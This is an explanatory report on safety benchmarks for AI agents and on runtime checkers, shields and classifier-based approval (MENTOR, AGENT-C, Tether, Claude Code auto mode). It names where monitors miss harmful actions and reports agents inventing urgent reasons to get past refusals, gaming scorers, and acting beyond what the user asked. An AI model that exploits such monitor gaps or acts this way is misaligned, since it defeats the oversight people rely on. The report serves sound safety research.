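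One commenter illustrated Wentworth's argument with invented numbers. Suppose early AI carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe and superintelligence a 99 percent risk. Humanity then has a 0.9 percent chance of surviving both (0.9 × 0.01). If a billion dollars spent on control halves the first risk, the chance rises to 0.95 percent. If the same sum spent on making superintelligence safe lowers the second risk to 98 percent, the chance rises to 1.8 percent, a gain 18 times as large. The commenter still thought both investments worthwhile. The comparison depends heavily on the assumed 99 percent risk. If superintelligence also carried a 10 percent risk, and a billion dollars could halve that too, the two investments would be worth the same.

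## Why coding and office tasks replaced games as test environments

In 2017, both groups that added checks on learning agents' actions tested them on Atari games. Researchers testing language-model agents in 2026 mostly use software projects, simulated offices and simulated customer-service desks. The environment determines which harms can occur in a test and how reliably researchers can count them.

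### What games offered and what they lacked

Atari games became a standard test after 2013, when researchers released software that lets a program play them. *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) recounts the reasons given at the time. The games were varied, and each was interesting enough to resemble problems an agent might meet in practice. People outside the research had designed them, so researchers could not tailor the test to their own methods.

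Games were convenient for safety work too. A fatal mistake does no harm, because the researcher can restart the game. The joystick has nine positions and one button, which makes at most 18 actions. The emulator, the program that imitates the console, keeps an exact record of every event and runs much faster than the original machine. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) lists scores for an agent that had trained on 90 billion frames of each game, which would take about 47 years at the console's 60 frames per second.

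Games contained nothing worth protecting. "In Atari there are no catastrophic actions," Saunders and colleagues wrote, since researchers do not care if their agents die millions of times. The team therefore had to choose which events to treat as catastrophes. This gave up one of Atari's advantages, because the people testing the Blocker also decided what it had to block.

Saunders and colleagues open their paper with examples of AI systems harming people. Microsoft's chatbot Tay repeated thousands of offensive tweets before the company took it down, and Facebook's algorithms helped spread false stories during the 2016 US election. Pong can't be used to test for these harms because it has no people to offend or mislead. Saunders and colleagues also considered it infeasible to simulate people accurately for many tasks, and thought that safety matters most in tasks involving people.

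### From Atari to the airline desk

| Date | Test environment | What the agent does | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | Atari games | Plays with a joystick | An outcome the researchers stipulated |
| November 2017 | AI Safety Gridworlds | Moves around a small grid | A low score on a hidden measure |
| November 2019 | Safety Gym | Steers a simulated robot | Running into obstacles |
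| 2021 to 2022 | Story writing | Writes the next sentence | Describing an injury |
| June 2024 | τ-bench | Serves a simulated customer | Leaving the wrong data in a database |
| August 2024 | SWE-bench Verified | Repairs real software | Failing the software's tests |

Leike and colleagues built their grid worlds because no comprehensive set of environments for safety problems existed. They saw the grids as minimal checks, since an algorithm that behaves unsafely in a simple grid is unlikely to behave safely in the real world. Passing such a check is much weaker evidence about real-world behavior than failing it.

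OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) added physical movement. It has three simulated robots (a simple one that slides on a flat surface, a car and a four-legged walker), three tasks and two levels of difficulty, for a total of 18 combinations. When a robot runs into clutter, the environment records the collision separately from the reward. The designer chooses an acceptable collision rate, and the learning algorithm adjusts the penalty for collisions until the agent meets that rate.

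Suppose, for example, that a self-driving taxi earns $10 per trip. Each hour, it makes six trips and has one collision if driven recklessly, or makes four trips and has 0.1 collisions if driven carefully. With a fine of F dollars per collision, reckless driving earns 60 − F an hour and careful driving earns 40 − 0.1F, so careful driving earns more only if F is above about $22. A designer who guessed $20 would get a reckless taxi, whereas an algorithm with a collision limit would keep raising the fine until the taxi met the limit.

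Safety Gym thus tested training more than runtime control. It needed no checker, and an agent could collide occasionally and still pass. OpenAI's *Benchmarking safe exploration in deep reinforcement learning* (2019) predicted that the difficulty of simulating things like human-AI interaction would push training from simulation into the real world. Some robot training did move that way, but for office tasks, language models soon became fluent enough to simulate a human customer.

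The two newest environments in the table began as tests of ability. SWE-bench, from 2023, gives an agent a reported problem in a real software project and runs tests on the agent's fix. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented a subset that people had checked. OpenAI wanted this subset partly because its risk policy treated the ability to complete software tasks without help as a sign of dangerous autonomy.

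### How τ-bench builds and scores a task

Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, launched τ-bench with an airline desk and a retail desk. Each task combines:

1. a database of customers and their reservations or orders;
2. tools that let the agent search and change the database;
3. a policy document, which the agent receives in its instructions;
4. a simulated customer, played by a second language model with its own instructions;
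5. an answer key, which includes the correct final state of the database.

The agent talks to the customer and makes tool calls until the conversation ends. The scoring program then compares the database with the answer key. The conversation can take any course as long as the final data are correct. In some tasks the correct result is no change, for example when a customer asks for a cancellation that the policy forbids.

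Because an agent's results vary from run to run, τ-bench also reports passᵏ, the chance that k separate runs of a task all succeed. If an agent succeeds in c of n runs, the estimate is the number of ways to choose k of the c successes divided by the number of ways to choose k of the n runs. An agent that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.8 for k = 1, 0.4 for k = 3, and 0 for k = 5. The measure suits a business that serves the same kind of customer thousands of times.

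### Why the tests moved

The grid worlds and Safety Gym were both released before March 2020, when Agent57 became the first agent to beat the standard human score on all 57 Atari games in the usual set. Researchers therefore did not leave Atari because it no longer challenged them. *Learning Transferable Domain Priors for Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) explains its choice of those two over Atari by saying that the usual tasks measured learning "without much consideration given to aspects relating to safety". Agent57's high scores did not solve the safety problem, because it could die any number of times while it learned. The Road Runner Blocker had not solved it either, since some deaths still occurred.

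A bigger reason is that agents no longer start from nothing. An Atari agent began by pressing buttons at random and needed millions of frames to improve, so its environment had to run fast and restart easily. A pretrained language model has learned from a vast amount of text and can attempt a customer's request immediately. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) report in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4o completed 35 percent of τ-bench's airline tasks. The benchmark has only 50 of these tasks, far too few for an agent to learn the job from scratch.

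Pretraining made office tests possible, but language models could still be tested on games. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes tests of language models on text versions of the 2017 grid worlds. The prompts gave only the grid, the agent's identity and the available actions, and the models chose valid actions almost every time.

Coding and office tasks may also have appealed to researchers because a second model can read what a language-model agent does. A tool call named "cancel_reservation" is meaningful without the screen that a model would need to interpret a joystick movement. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) tested how well models judge such records, using 2,160 runs of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. The judge gave the same verdict 98.2 percent of the time when it read the same run twice, but it agreed with the benchmark's own scoring only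 56.2 percent of the time.

Two people also labeled 120 of the runs and confirmed 11 in which the agent had made a change the policy forbade. The judge passed 10 or 11 of these, depending on what it could read. A judge using a stronger model passed 6. When that judge also had the policy document, it caught all 11 but failed most of the correct runs. A simple rule that compared whether a change had occurred with whether the answer key expected one also caught all 11, but a deployed service could not use it because it has no answer key.

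Readable actions therefore allow models to act as judges, but don't make their judgments reliable. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) counts 28 benchmarks out of 40 that score by fixed rules, so most don't depend on model judges. Readability explains the interest in using models as runtime monitors better than it explains the choice of test environments.

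The strongest case for coding tests today is that many agents write code. Claude wrote over 90 percent of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to an October Infobae report on the company's filing to go public. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) also took its 90 percent figure from that filing. Leading engineers at both Anthropic and OpenAI had said in January that AI wrote 100 percent of their code, according to Nolan's *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (2026).

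But this cannot be why researchers first chose such tests. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* puts Claude's share of Anthropic's code in the low single digits in February 2025, months after SWE-bench Verified and τ-bench had appeared. The benchmarks' designers may have expected heavy use, but it had not happened yet. AI companies are also unusually keen users of their own products, so their figures are weak evidence about other workplaces.

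Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding tool between October 2025 and April 2026. Some 56 percent of sessions consisted of writing, fixing or testing code, or directing other agents. Office work grew even in this tool for programmers, with document writing and data analysis roughly doubling from 10 to 20 percent of sessions. The data cover only one company's coding tool, so they cannot show how much of all agent use is coding.

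Money and fashion probably played a part. Sierra sells the kind of agent that τ-bench tests, and says its experience deploying agents shaped the latest version. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) notes that the benchmark became a standard figure in announcements of new models, and once every developer reports a score, new developers have to report one too. This evidence doesn't show how much safety research would have kept using games if funding had been different. The dates best fit a combined explanation in which pretraining made the new tests possible and the prospect of commercial use determined which ones people built. Actual commercial use later gave researchers a good reason to keep them.

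### What the scores miss

A simulated airline only resembles a real one, whereas a copy of Pong is the same game. *Agent-Diff* (2026) describes the resulting trade-off between imitation tools, which give repeatable results but may behave unlike real business software, and live services, which are realistic but change over time. *T1-Bench* (2026), a newer set of service tasks, uses fixed data and working tools to keep its results repeatable.

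The scoring is also less exact. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that did nothing would succeed in 38 percent of τ-bench's airline tasks, three percentage points more than the GPT-4o agent. The do-nothing agent received credit whenever the right answer was to refuse, even though it had not read the policy. Seven of the ten agent benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues assessed in detail had flaws in how they scored outcomes.

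Some answer keys are wrong too. Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for τ-bench lists known faults in 24 of the 50 airline tasks. *SABER* (2025) gives examples, including contradictory booking policies and a customer who asks to pay with "the credit card" when several are on file. Coding tests have similar faults. OpenAI examined the 27.6 percent of SWE-bench Verified tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 percent of them, or about one in six tasks in the whole benchmark, had tests that rejected correct repairs.

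In at least one case, such faults distorted scores more than rankings. Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. Fixing them raised scores by up to 12 percentage points but left the order of 19 agents almost unchanged. The faulty benchmark was therefore still useful for choosing between models, but estimating how often an agent causes harm requires accurate scores.

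Comparing the final database with a correct answer key can miss a violation. τ-bench's policy requires the agent to get the customer's confirmation before changing anything, but the final database looks the same whether or not the agent asked. *PolicyGuard* (2026) classifies 29 of the 43 requirements in the τ²-bench airline policy as rules about process, which nobody can check from the contents of a single tool call. Im cites a study of the same airline desk in which 8 to 17 percent of the calls that changed data broke the policy even though the final data were correct.

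*Soteria* (2026) reports 29 violations across 50 airline tasks by an agent without safeguards. In one run that received full credit, the agent canceled two reservations without first checking whether the customer had already flown. It had upgraded one of them to business class to make it eligible for cancellation. *Soteria* also counts the upgrade as a violation, but the final database matched the answer key, so the benchmark's designers may have considered the upgrade allowed. Careful readers can disagree about what such a policy forbids, a problem that did not arise in Pong, where the forbidden area was the bottom of the screen.

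Even simple labels can be wrong. *Write Once, Check Many* (2026) had to correct its labels for τ-bench violations. Most of the recorded runs reused tool-call IDs, so the labeling program had matched some completed actions with the results of unrelated ones. The paper also dropped two policies whose wording was ambiguous.

### The SOP-Bench scorer

In *MENTOR* (October 2026), Anand, Chatzi and colleagues reported a more basic fault in SOP-Bench, which tests whether agents follow written business procedures. They found it while testing a shield for such agents. In one set of tasks, the agent has to look up details such as a patient's insurance status and then use them to register the patient.

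The simulated registration tool ignores the details the agent supplies and always returns the correct answer stored for that patient. The scoring program checks only what the tools return, not the information the agent put into each call. An agent can therefore look up an insurance status, enter a different one and still pass.

Over five attempts at each of 35 tasks without a shield, 68 percent of Qwen3's "successful" runs and 48 percent of Llama 3.1's included a registration that did not match the lookups. With a shield that delivered its advice as text, no successful run had this fault, because one of the shield's rules blocks mismatched registrations. SOP-Bench's score could not show this benefit because it counted the faulty runs as successes.

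### Records without approvals or times

Atari researchers could replay a game frame by frame. Testing rules about order and time on office agents requires a similarly complete record. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) examined whether existing records are good enough. Its main source was AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, travel and other office tasks in which some of the material the agent reads contains planted instructions.

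The researchers wrote five general rules in a form of temporal logic, such as "no deletion without an earlier approval", and used a standard program to check recorded sessions against them. The rules flagged 70.1 percent of the successful attacks but also 29.3 percent of ordinary runs. These false positives occurred because none of the 6,899 runs contained an approval, so the rule against unapproved deletions flagged every deletion and worked no better than a list of forbidden words.

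Each AgentDojo run has exactly one user message, which sets the task, so the user never has a later turn in which to approve anything. Better software therefore could not recover the missing approvals. The records also lack timestamps, so researchers cannot use them to test a rule such as "only within 24 hours of consent".

They are good enough for some rules about earlier events. When Kekatos and colleagues flagged only transfers to people who had not appeared in the account's earlier data, false positives in the banking tasks fell from 11 to 6 of the 25 ordinary runs (44 to 24 percent), while detection of successful attacks fell from 79 to 70 percent. The number of ordinary runs was small, but pooled data from many models showed the same pattern.

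τ-bench runs, by contrast, average about seven user messages, and in 52.5 percent of the 1,980 records the user gives permission before the agent changes anything. But τ-bench contains no labeled attacks. Kekatos and colleagues suggest combining its conversations with AgentDojo's attacks. They also propose that benchmarks record twelve details of every event, including its time, any approval, and the state before and after.

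Saunders and colleagues separated catastrophes from ordinary mistakes, but the survey of 40 benchmarks found that few weight harms by severity. An agent that sends one clumsy email may therefore get the same score as one that deletes a customer's records. Different safety benchmarks also rank the same models differently, according to *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026).

### Where games and simulators remain

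Office tasks replaced games mainly for language-model agents. Researchers who train robots and other learning agents still need environments where a crash does no harm and an agent can practice millions of times. The survey *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022) calls Safety Gym one of the most popular public benchmarks for safe reinforcement learning. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) is a later collection of such environments, and *CRAX* (2026) is a new one built for speed.

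Researchers also still use Atari games. They built shields for them in 2021 and 2023, and in 2025 used Seaquest to test a shield that repairs its own specification. These methods need an environment whose rules a person can state exactly or a program can learn from long practice, and a game still meets that need more easily than airline customer service does.

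## Rules and human approval for deployed agents, 2025 to 2026

Companies that deploy language-model agents usually already have written rules for the job, such as a refund policy or a travel manual. From late 2025, several research teams turned such documents into checkers that block an agent's tool calls, much as the 2017 shields blocked a learner's actions. Makers of coding agents relied more on people, who had to approve each action. In August 2026, one of these companies replaced most of that human approval with a classifier.

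The newer checkers do not need the model of the environment that a 2017 shield required, but they avoid needing it in different ways, which affects what they can guarantee.

### Identity before order details

The retail policy in τ-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service, requires the agent to confirm a customer's identity before doing anything else. In one task, a customer named Sofia Li wants to return a digital camera and gives an order number. In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested an agent on this task while it was guarded by DynaGuard, a language model trained to judge whether actions follow a policy. The agent immediately looked up the order and disclosed its details without confirming her identity.

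The same lookup would have been correct one step later, so a checker has to know what came before it. Kamath and colleagues built a system called AGENT-C that keeps a record of every tool call and its result. Developers write the rules in a small formal language. The rule for this case applies whenever the agent calls the tool that shows an order. The agent must already have searched for the customer by email address, and three conditions must hold:

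- the search found a customer;
- the order exists;
- the order belongs to that customer.

When the agent writes a tool call, AGENT-C handles it as follows:

1. It reads the tool's name and the details the agent has filled in.
2. It looks up any facts the rules depend on, such as who owns the order.
3. It adds the proposed call to the record and passes both the record and the rules to a solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together. The solver checks whether the session could still continue to its end without breaking a rule.
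4. If so, the call goes ahead. If not, AGENT-C discards it and has the model generate another.
5. After a set number of failures, it adds an error message to the record, which the model reads before its next attempt.

In Li's case, the record contains no identity check, and one made after the lookup would be too late, so the solver rejects the call. Once the agent has asked for an email address and found the matching customer, the solver accepts the same call.

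This rule depends only on the order of calls and on facts in the store's database, so AGENT-C does not have to predict anything. Kamath and colleagues prove that if the record complies with the rules, it still complies after any call that AGENT-C allows. But their solver applies a weaker test than the safety games behind the 2017 shields. The solver checks only that at least one compliant continuation exists, whereas a shield must be able to avoid a violation whatever the environment does.

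The difference matters for rules that require an action later. Suppose an agent that opens a file must close it before finishing, and may close it only after a successful backup. AGENT-C would let the agent open the file, because the backup might succeed. If every backup then failed, the agent could not finish without breaking a rule. AGENT-C marks a session that ends this way with an error, and the proof about complete sessions does not cover it.

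### What 100 percent means

Kamath and colleagues tested AGENT-C on τ-bench's 165 retail and airline tasks and on 34 new ones in which the customer wants something the policy forbids. Overall, conformance to the policy rose from 77.4 to 100 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7 to 100 percent for GPT-5. Task completion also rose, from 71.8 to 75.2 percent for Claude and from 66.1 to 70.6 percent for GPT-5. A task counted as completed only if the agent also followed the policy, so these gains include tasks the agents had previously finished by breaking a rule.

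The overall figures combine very different situations:

| Conformance without AGENT-C | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Retail, ordinary customers (115 tasks) | 93.0% | 91.9% |
| Airline, ordinary customers (50 tasks) | 70.0% | 71.3% |
| Retail, customers seeking something forbidden (17 tasks) | 23.5% | 70.6% |
| Airline, customers seeking something forbidden (17 tasks) | 47.1% | 78.4% |

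With AGENT-C, every figure in the table became 100 percent, as the proof implies, because the system refuses any call that would break a written rule. The experiment shows that the software works and that agents can usually still do their job, but not that the written rules match what the store wants, and the paper's own examples contain gaps.

The store's policy accepts identification by email address or by name and postal code, but the rule printed for Li's case accepts only an email address, so it would block a lookup for a customer properly identified by name and postal code. A second rule is too permissive. The policy allows a refund to the original payment method or to an existing gift card, but the printed rule accepts any payment method with "gift_card" in its name, without checking whose card it is. A refund to a stranger's gift card would pass unless another rule or the refund tool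 blocked it.

Some conditions also depend on the agent's own report. Where the policy requires the customer's confirmation, the researchers added a tool that only records that the customer has agreed. The agent calls this tool itself, so a rule that relies on it can establish that the agent recorded a confirmation, but not that the customer gave one.

Writing rules in a formal language takes expertise, so Kamath and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 translate the retail policy. Its version contained some redundant checks, but Qwen3-8B, a small model, got the same scores with it as with the handwritten rules. The comparison included only ordinary customers, who would be unlikely to expose a gap like the one for gift cards.

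### A travel manual as a safety game

MENTOR, the system that Anand and colleagues published in October 2026, is closer to the original shields. Their paper presents it as an adaptation of shielding from reinforcement learning and cites a survey by Könighofer and Bloem, who both worked on the 2017 shield. Its main example is an agent that has to book a business-class trip from Toronto to Chicago under a manual with three rules:

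1. Check the distance before any booking.
2. Do not book flights for distances under 500 kilometers.
3. Book business class only if there is an urgent reason and no economy seat is available.

Language models translate the manual into temporal logic once, before any agent uses it. The first rule becomes

¬(book train ∨ book flight) W (check distance)

where W, "weak until", means that the left side must hold until the right side happens, or forever if it never does. The second becomes G(short distance → G ¬book flight), which rules out flights on a route from the moment the agent learns that it is short. MENTOR tracks each route separately, so checking the distance to Chicago does not permit a booking to Montreal.

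An agent could obey both formulas by doing nothing. MENTOR therefore adds F(successful booking), which requires that a booking eventually succeed. The 2017 shields could not enforce this type of rule, because no finite delay violates it. An office task does end, however, and the agent must declare the end by calling "done". MENTOR blocks that call until the booking succeeds. In one set of tests, it stopped blocking the call after 25 calls, which let an agent that could not complete the task end it anyway.

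A program then turns the formulas into a game in which the agent chooses a tool and the environment determines the result, such as a short or long distance, or a booking that succeeds or fails. MENTOR needs to model only the few kinds of result that matter to the rules, not the whole travel business. In each position, the program marks the calls that would break a rule immediately or make a later violation unavoidable. It also marks the calls that bring the agent closer to meeting its outstanding duties, and MENTOR bases its advice on these.

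The third rule depends on the details of a call rather than on which tool the agent uses, so a solver checks it separately. The solver can also find details that would be acceptable. The example then runs like this:

| Step | What the agent tries | What MENTOR does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Books a train | Blocks it, quotes the first rule and suggests checking the distance |
| 2 | Makes another booking | Blocks it for the same reason |
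| 3 | Checks the distance, which is 700 kilometers | Allows it and adds a reminder that the booking is still due |
| 4 | Books a business-class flight | Blocks it and suggests the same flight in economy |
| 5 | Books the economy flight | Allows it, and the agent may now finish |

MENTOR can also intervene while the agent is writing a tool call, if the model's internal probabilities are accessible. It sets the probability of forbidden tool names to zero and raises the probability of helpful ones.

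### Agents that were told only "no"

Anand and colleagues ran each task five times and counted it as a success only if all five runs complied with the manual and completed the task. The table shows results for two commercial models that received MENTOR's advice as text.

| Set of tasks | GPT-5.4 mini, without and with MENTOR | Claude Haiku 4.5, without and with MENTOR |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 62% → 77% | 64% → 72% |
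| Sneaky Sasquatch | 49% → 63% | 58% → 72% |
| Retail | 21% → 40% | 23% → 26% |
| Airline | 34% → 61% | 55% → 64% |

Each set had between 43 and 57 tasks, so the smallest gains could be due to chance. Weaker models gained more on two other sets. With a shield, Llama 3.1 went from passing all five runs on none of the tasks to passing all five on 76 percent of the banking tasks and 85 percent of the healthcare tasks. Gemma 4, a small open model, reached 72 percent on the Operations tasks with a shield, more than either commercial model reached without one.

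Much of the benefit seems to come from the advice. Anand and colleagues found that the most common failure under other checkers was stalling, in which the agent repeated a blocked call or tried other blocked calls until it ran out of steps. AgentSpec, a rule-based checker, correctly blocked a business-class booking in 13 of 20 runs of one task but offered no alternative, and in 5 runs the agent never booked a flight. In the Atari experiments, the game continued after a block, but an office agent that stalls leaves its task unfinished, so it is of little use even if it does no harm.

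Telling an agent why its call was blocked does not necessarily help. DynaGuard blocked 50 calls in a row by one agent, each time with the explanation that the agent needed the customer's confirmation. The manual did not require confirmation for those calls, which included simple lookups, so the agent had no way to satisfy DynaGuard. In the business-class task, when agents ran without a shield, the booking tool refused their calls with a message that business class required an urgent need, and the agents often invented one. MENTOR suggested economy instead. In the single run where the agent still made up an urgent need, MENTOR blocked the call because the user had never stated one.

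These are examples from recorded runs, and the paper does not report how often stalling occurred. Llama 3.1 sometimes kept repeating blocked calls even after MENTOR told it what to do, but improved when MENTOR intervened while the model was writing the call.

### Language models inside the checker

MENTOR's decisions follow mechanically from the formulas and the recorded events, but language models supply both.

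To translate the manual, one model writes the formulas, while a second invents sample sessions and labels each as allowed or forbidden. An ordinary program checks the formulas against the labels, and the models revise their work until the two agree or the attempts run out. A third model settles any remaining disagreements. Anand and colleagues acknowledge that agreement does not prove the translation correct. If the first two models misread an ambiguous rule in the same way, the comparison would not reveal the error. In the main experiments, Claude Opus 5 filled all three model roles.

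Results depended heavily on which model translated the manual. On the Operations tasks, an agent based on Qwen3 passed all three runs on 64 percent of tasks with Claude Opus 5's translation, but on only 34 percent with a Claude Sonnet model's.

During operation, another model, the labeler, reads the user's request and any tool results written in ordinary language. In the travel example, it records that the request gave no urgent reason and that the distance is at least 500 kilometers. If it wrongly recorded an urgent reason, the solver could approve business class even though the solver itself made no error. In one set of tasks, the Qwen3 agent passed all three runs on 80 percent of tasks when GPT-4.1 was the labeler, and on 2 to 7 percent with five open models. The choice of labeler made little difference on the retail tasks.

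The shield for the Atari game Seaquest got its facts directly from the simulator, but MENTOR has to rely on a model's reading of a text. Reading a text for facts is a smaller task than judging a whole session, and Anand and colleagues trained a small open model to do it nearly as well as GPT-4.1.

### Tracking influence and testing effects

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, built a checker called FORGE that records which earlier events may have influenced each action, even across several agents and tools. Suppose an agent reads a document from an outside company, then an internal file with secrets, and then tries to email an outside address. Sending email is normally harmless, but a one-line rule in FORGE blocks any external message that depends on both untrusted material and secret data. The rule applies even if the material passed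 through several other steps.

FORGE makes no assumption about why an agent attempts something, so it also covers an agent that means harm. Its guarantee assumes, however, that the rules faithfully represent what the user wants. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) point out in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* that FORGE's rules can require something to have happened before an action but cannot require a follow-up.

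All these checkers judge a tool call by its name and details, which works poorly for an agent that can run any program, because the text of a command may reveal little about what the program will do. In *Tether*, Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026) instead run each command in a disposable copy of the file system and hold back its network requests. Their system, also called Tether, observes which files the command reads and writes and which hosts it tries to contact. It lets the effects take place only if they comply with the rules, and otherwise discards the copy. The 2017 shield, by contrast, used a model to predict an action's effects.

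Tether also tracks sensitive data from file to file. An agent may upload a harmless status report, but if it then copies a confidential inventory into the report, Tether blocks the same upload command. People can also use Lean, a proof-checking language, to state and prove properties of the whole set of rules, such as that secret data never leaves the machine. The team proved seven such properties for the rules in its tests.

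Tether blocked all 344 harmful runs within its scope and 4.7 percent of 1,590 harmless ones. The team had refined the rules on benchmark sessions, so results on unfamiliar tasks may be worse. Harmful runs are also much rarer in real use than in these tests. If one run in 1,000 were harmful, a checker with these error rates would block about 47 harmless runs for every harmful one.

The limited scope of formal checkers is a larger problem. Sistla and colleagues found that 28.2 percent of the runs in one benchmark and 22.1 percent in the other could not be judged without understanding their content, for example when an agent maliciously changed the code in a file it was allowed to edit. They conclude that no formal checker can handle such cases, which leaves people or other models to judge them.

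### From approving to watching

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveyed 15 agent systems that pause for human approval and found that most asked about one command or call at a time. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, did this by default, though users could turn on full auto-approval.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports that users with more experience used full auto-approval more often and also interrupted the agent more often. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40 percent. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5 percent of its turns, compared with about 9 percent for more experienced users.

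According to Anthropic, new users approve each action beforehand and so seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The company concludes that regulators should not require a person to approve every action, since this would add friction without necessarily adding safety. Anthropic sells the product and benefits from less friction, but the two trends fit its explanation.

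These findings are weaker evidence that experienced users catch dangerous actions. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32 percent of cases). In another 17 percent, they interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more guidance. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a small exploratory study of developers, found that some watched the agent's output and interrupted when needed, which partly replaced approving actions. These developers reviewed approval requests less closely.

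Human oversight also appeared to decrease as tasks became more complex. On Anthropic's service for outside developers, a person was involved in some way in 87 percent of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67 percent on the most complex. These estimates came from a model that tended to overestimate human involvement, so the true figures are probably lower.

### 139 hours a day

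The amount of human time that review takes explains much of the change. If a company's agents make 100,000 tool calls a day and a person spends five seconds on each, the work takes about 139 hours a day. The company would need more than 17 people working eight-hour shifts without a break. In the labor formula from the Atari experiments, the human work ended when the Blocker took over, but here people would have to do it every day.

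Reviewing only the calls that matter most would take far less time. Anthropic estimated that 0.8 percent of tool calls on its service for developers were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, a company with 100,000 calls a day would have 800 irreversible ones, and a person would need about 13 hours to review them at one minute each. But the company would first need a way to identify those calls correctly.

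The 139 hours might also achieve very little. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 percent of permission requests. Most requests were probably harmless, so the figure alone does not show that users were careless. To measure attention directly, the company had an outside firm recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replace one permission request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it.

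Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. At five seconds per request, a reviewer in the example would reach that point in just over four minutes. The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own to lose, so people protecting their own projects might do better. Those who got through 50 requests may also have been the fastest clickers, which would exaggerate the decline.

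### A classifier as the approver

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans from August 14, 2026. In auto mode, a language model checks each risky action before it takes effect and either allows or blocks it. In the study with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands.

Auto mode resembles the Blocker of 2017, though Anthropic does not cite the earlier work. The Blocker learned from an overseer's decisions, while auto mode applies written instructions about what to block and when a user has given permission. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so that those explanations cannot lead it to a bad decision. Auto mode also resembles trusted monitoring, but Anthropic tuned it mainly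 for agents that overstep while trying to help.

An early version of the classifier blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 harmless calls and missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a request to tidy up a proposed code change does not clearly authorize overwriting the project's history.

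When auto mode blocks an action, it gives the agent the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it returns control to the user. This limits the kind of stalling that Anand and colleagues observed, but requires some human attention.

Outside tests of auto mode have had mixed results. Sistla and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic's competitor Google, ran it on the same sessions as Tether. It caught 91.6 percent of the harmful runs and blocked something in 9.7 percent of the harmless ones. The 9.7 percent is closer to Anthropic's 0.4 percent than it looks, because Anthropic's figure is per call and a run contains many calls. At that rate, a harmless run of 25 calls would have about a 9.5 percent chance of at least one block.

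*Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) reports much less favorable results. It tested the automatic checkers in three widely used coding agents on actions that went beyond the user's request, such as deleting someone else's files. The checkers wrongly approved between 54 and 93 percent of them. These actions were wrong only because of what the user had or had not asked for, whereas the commands shown to Anthropic's testers and classifier had been obviously dangerous. Most of the classifier's misses in Anthropic's own tests also involved actions that went beyond the user's request.

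People may still be better at deciding what they want than at inspecting each command. Claude Code users rejected 39 percent of the plans the agent presented, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. Many of the plan rejections probably concerned the software's design rather than its safety, but they suggest that users read the plans. *From Delegation to Action Approval* recommends that agents confirm a task's goal and limits at the start, proceed freely with low-risk actions and ask about risky ones. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.
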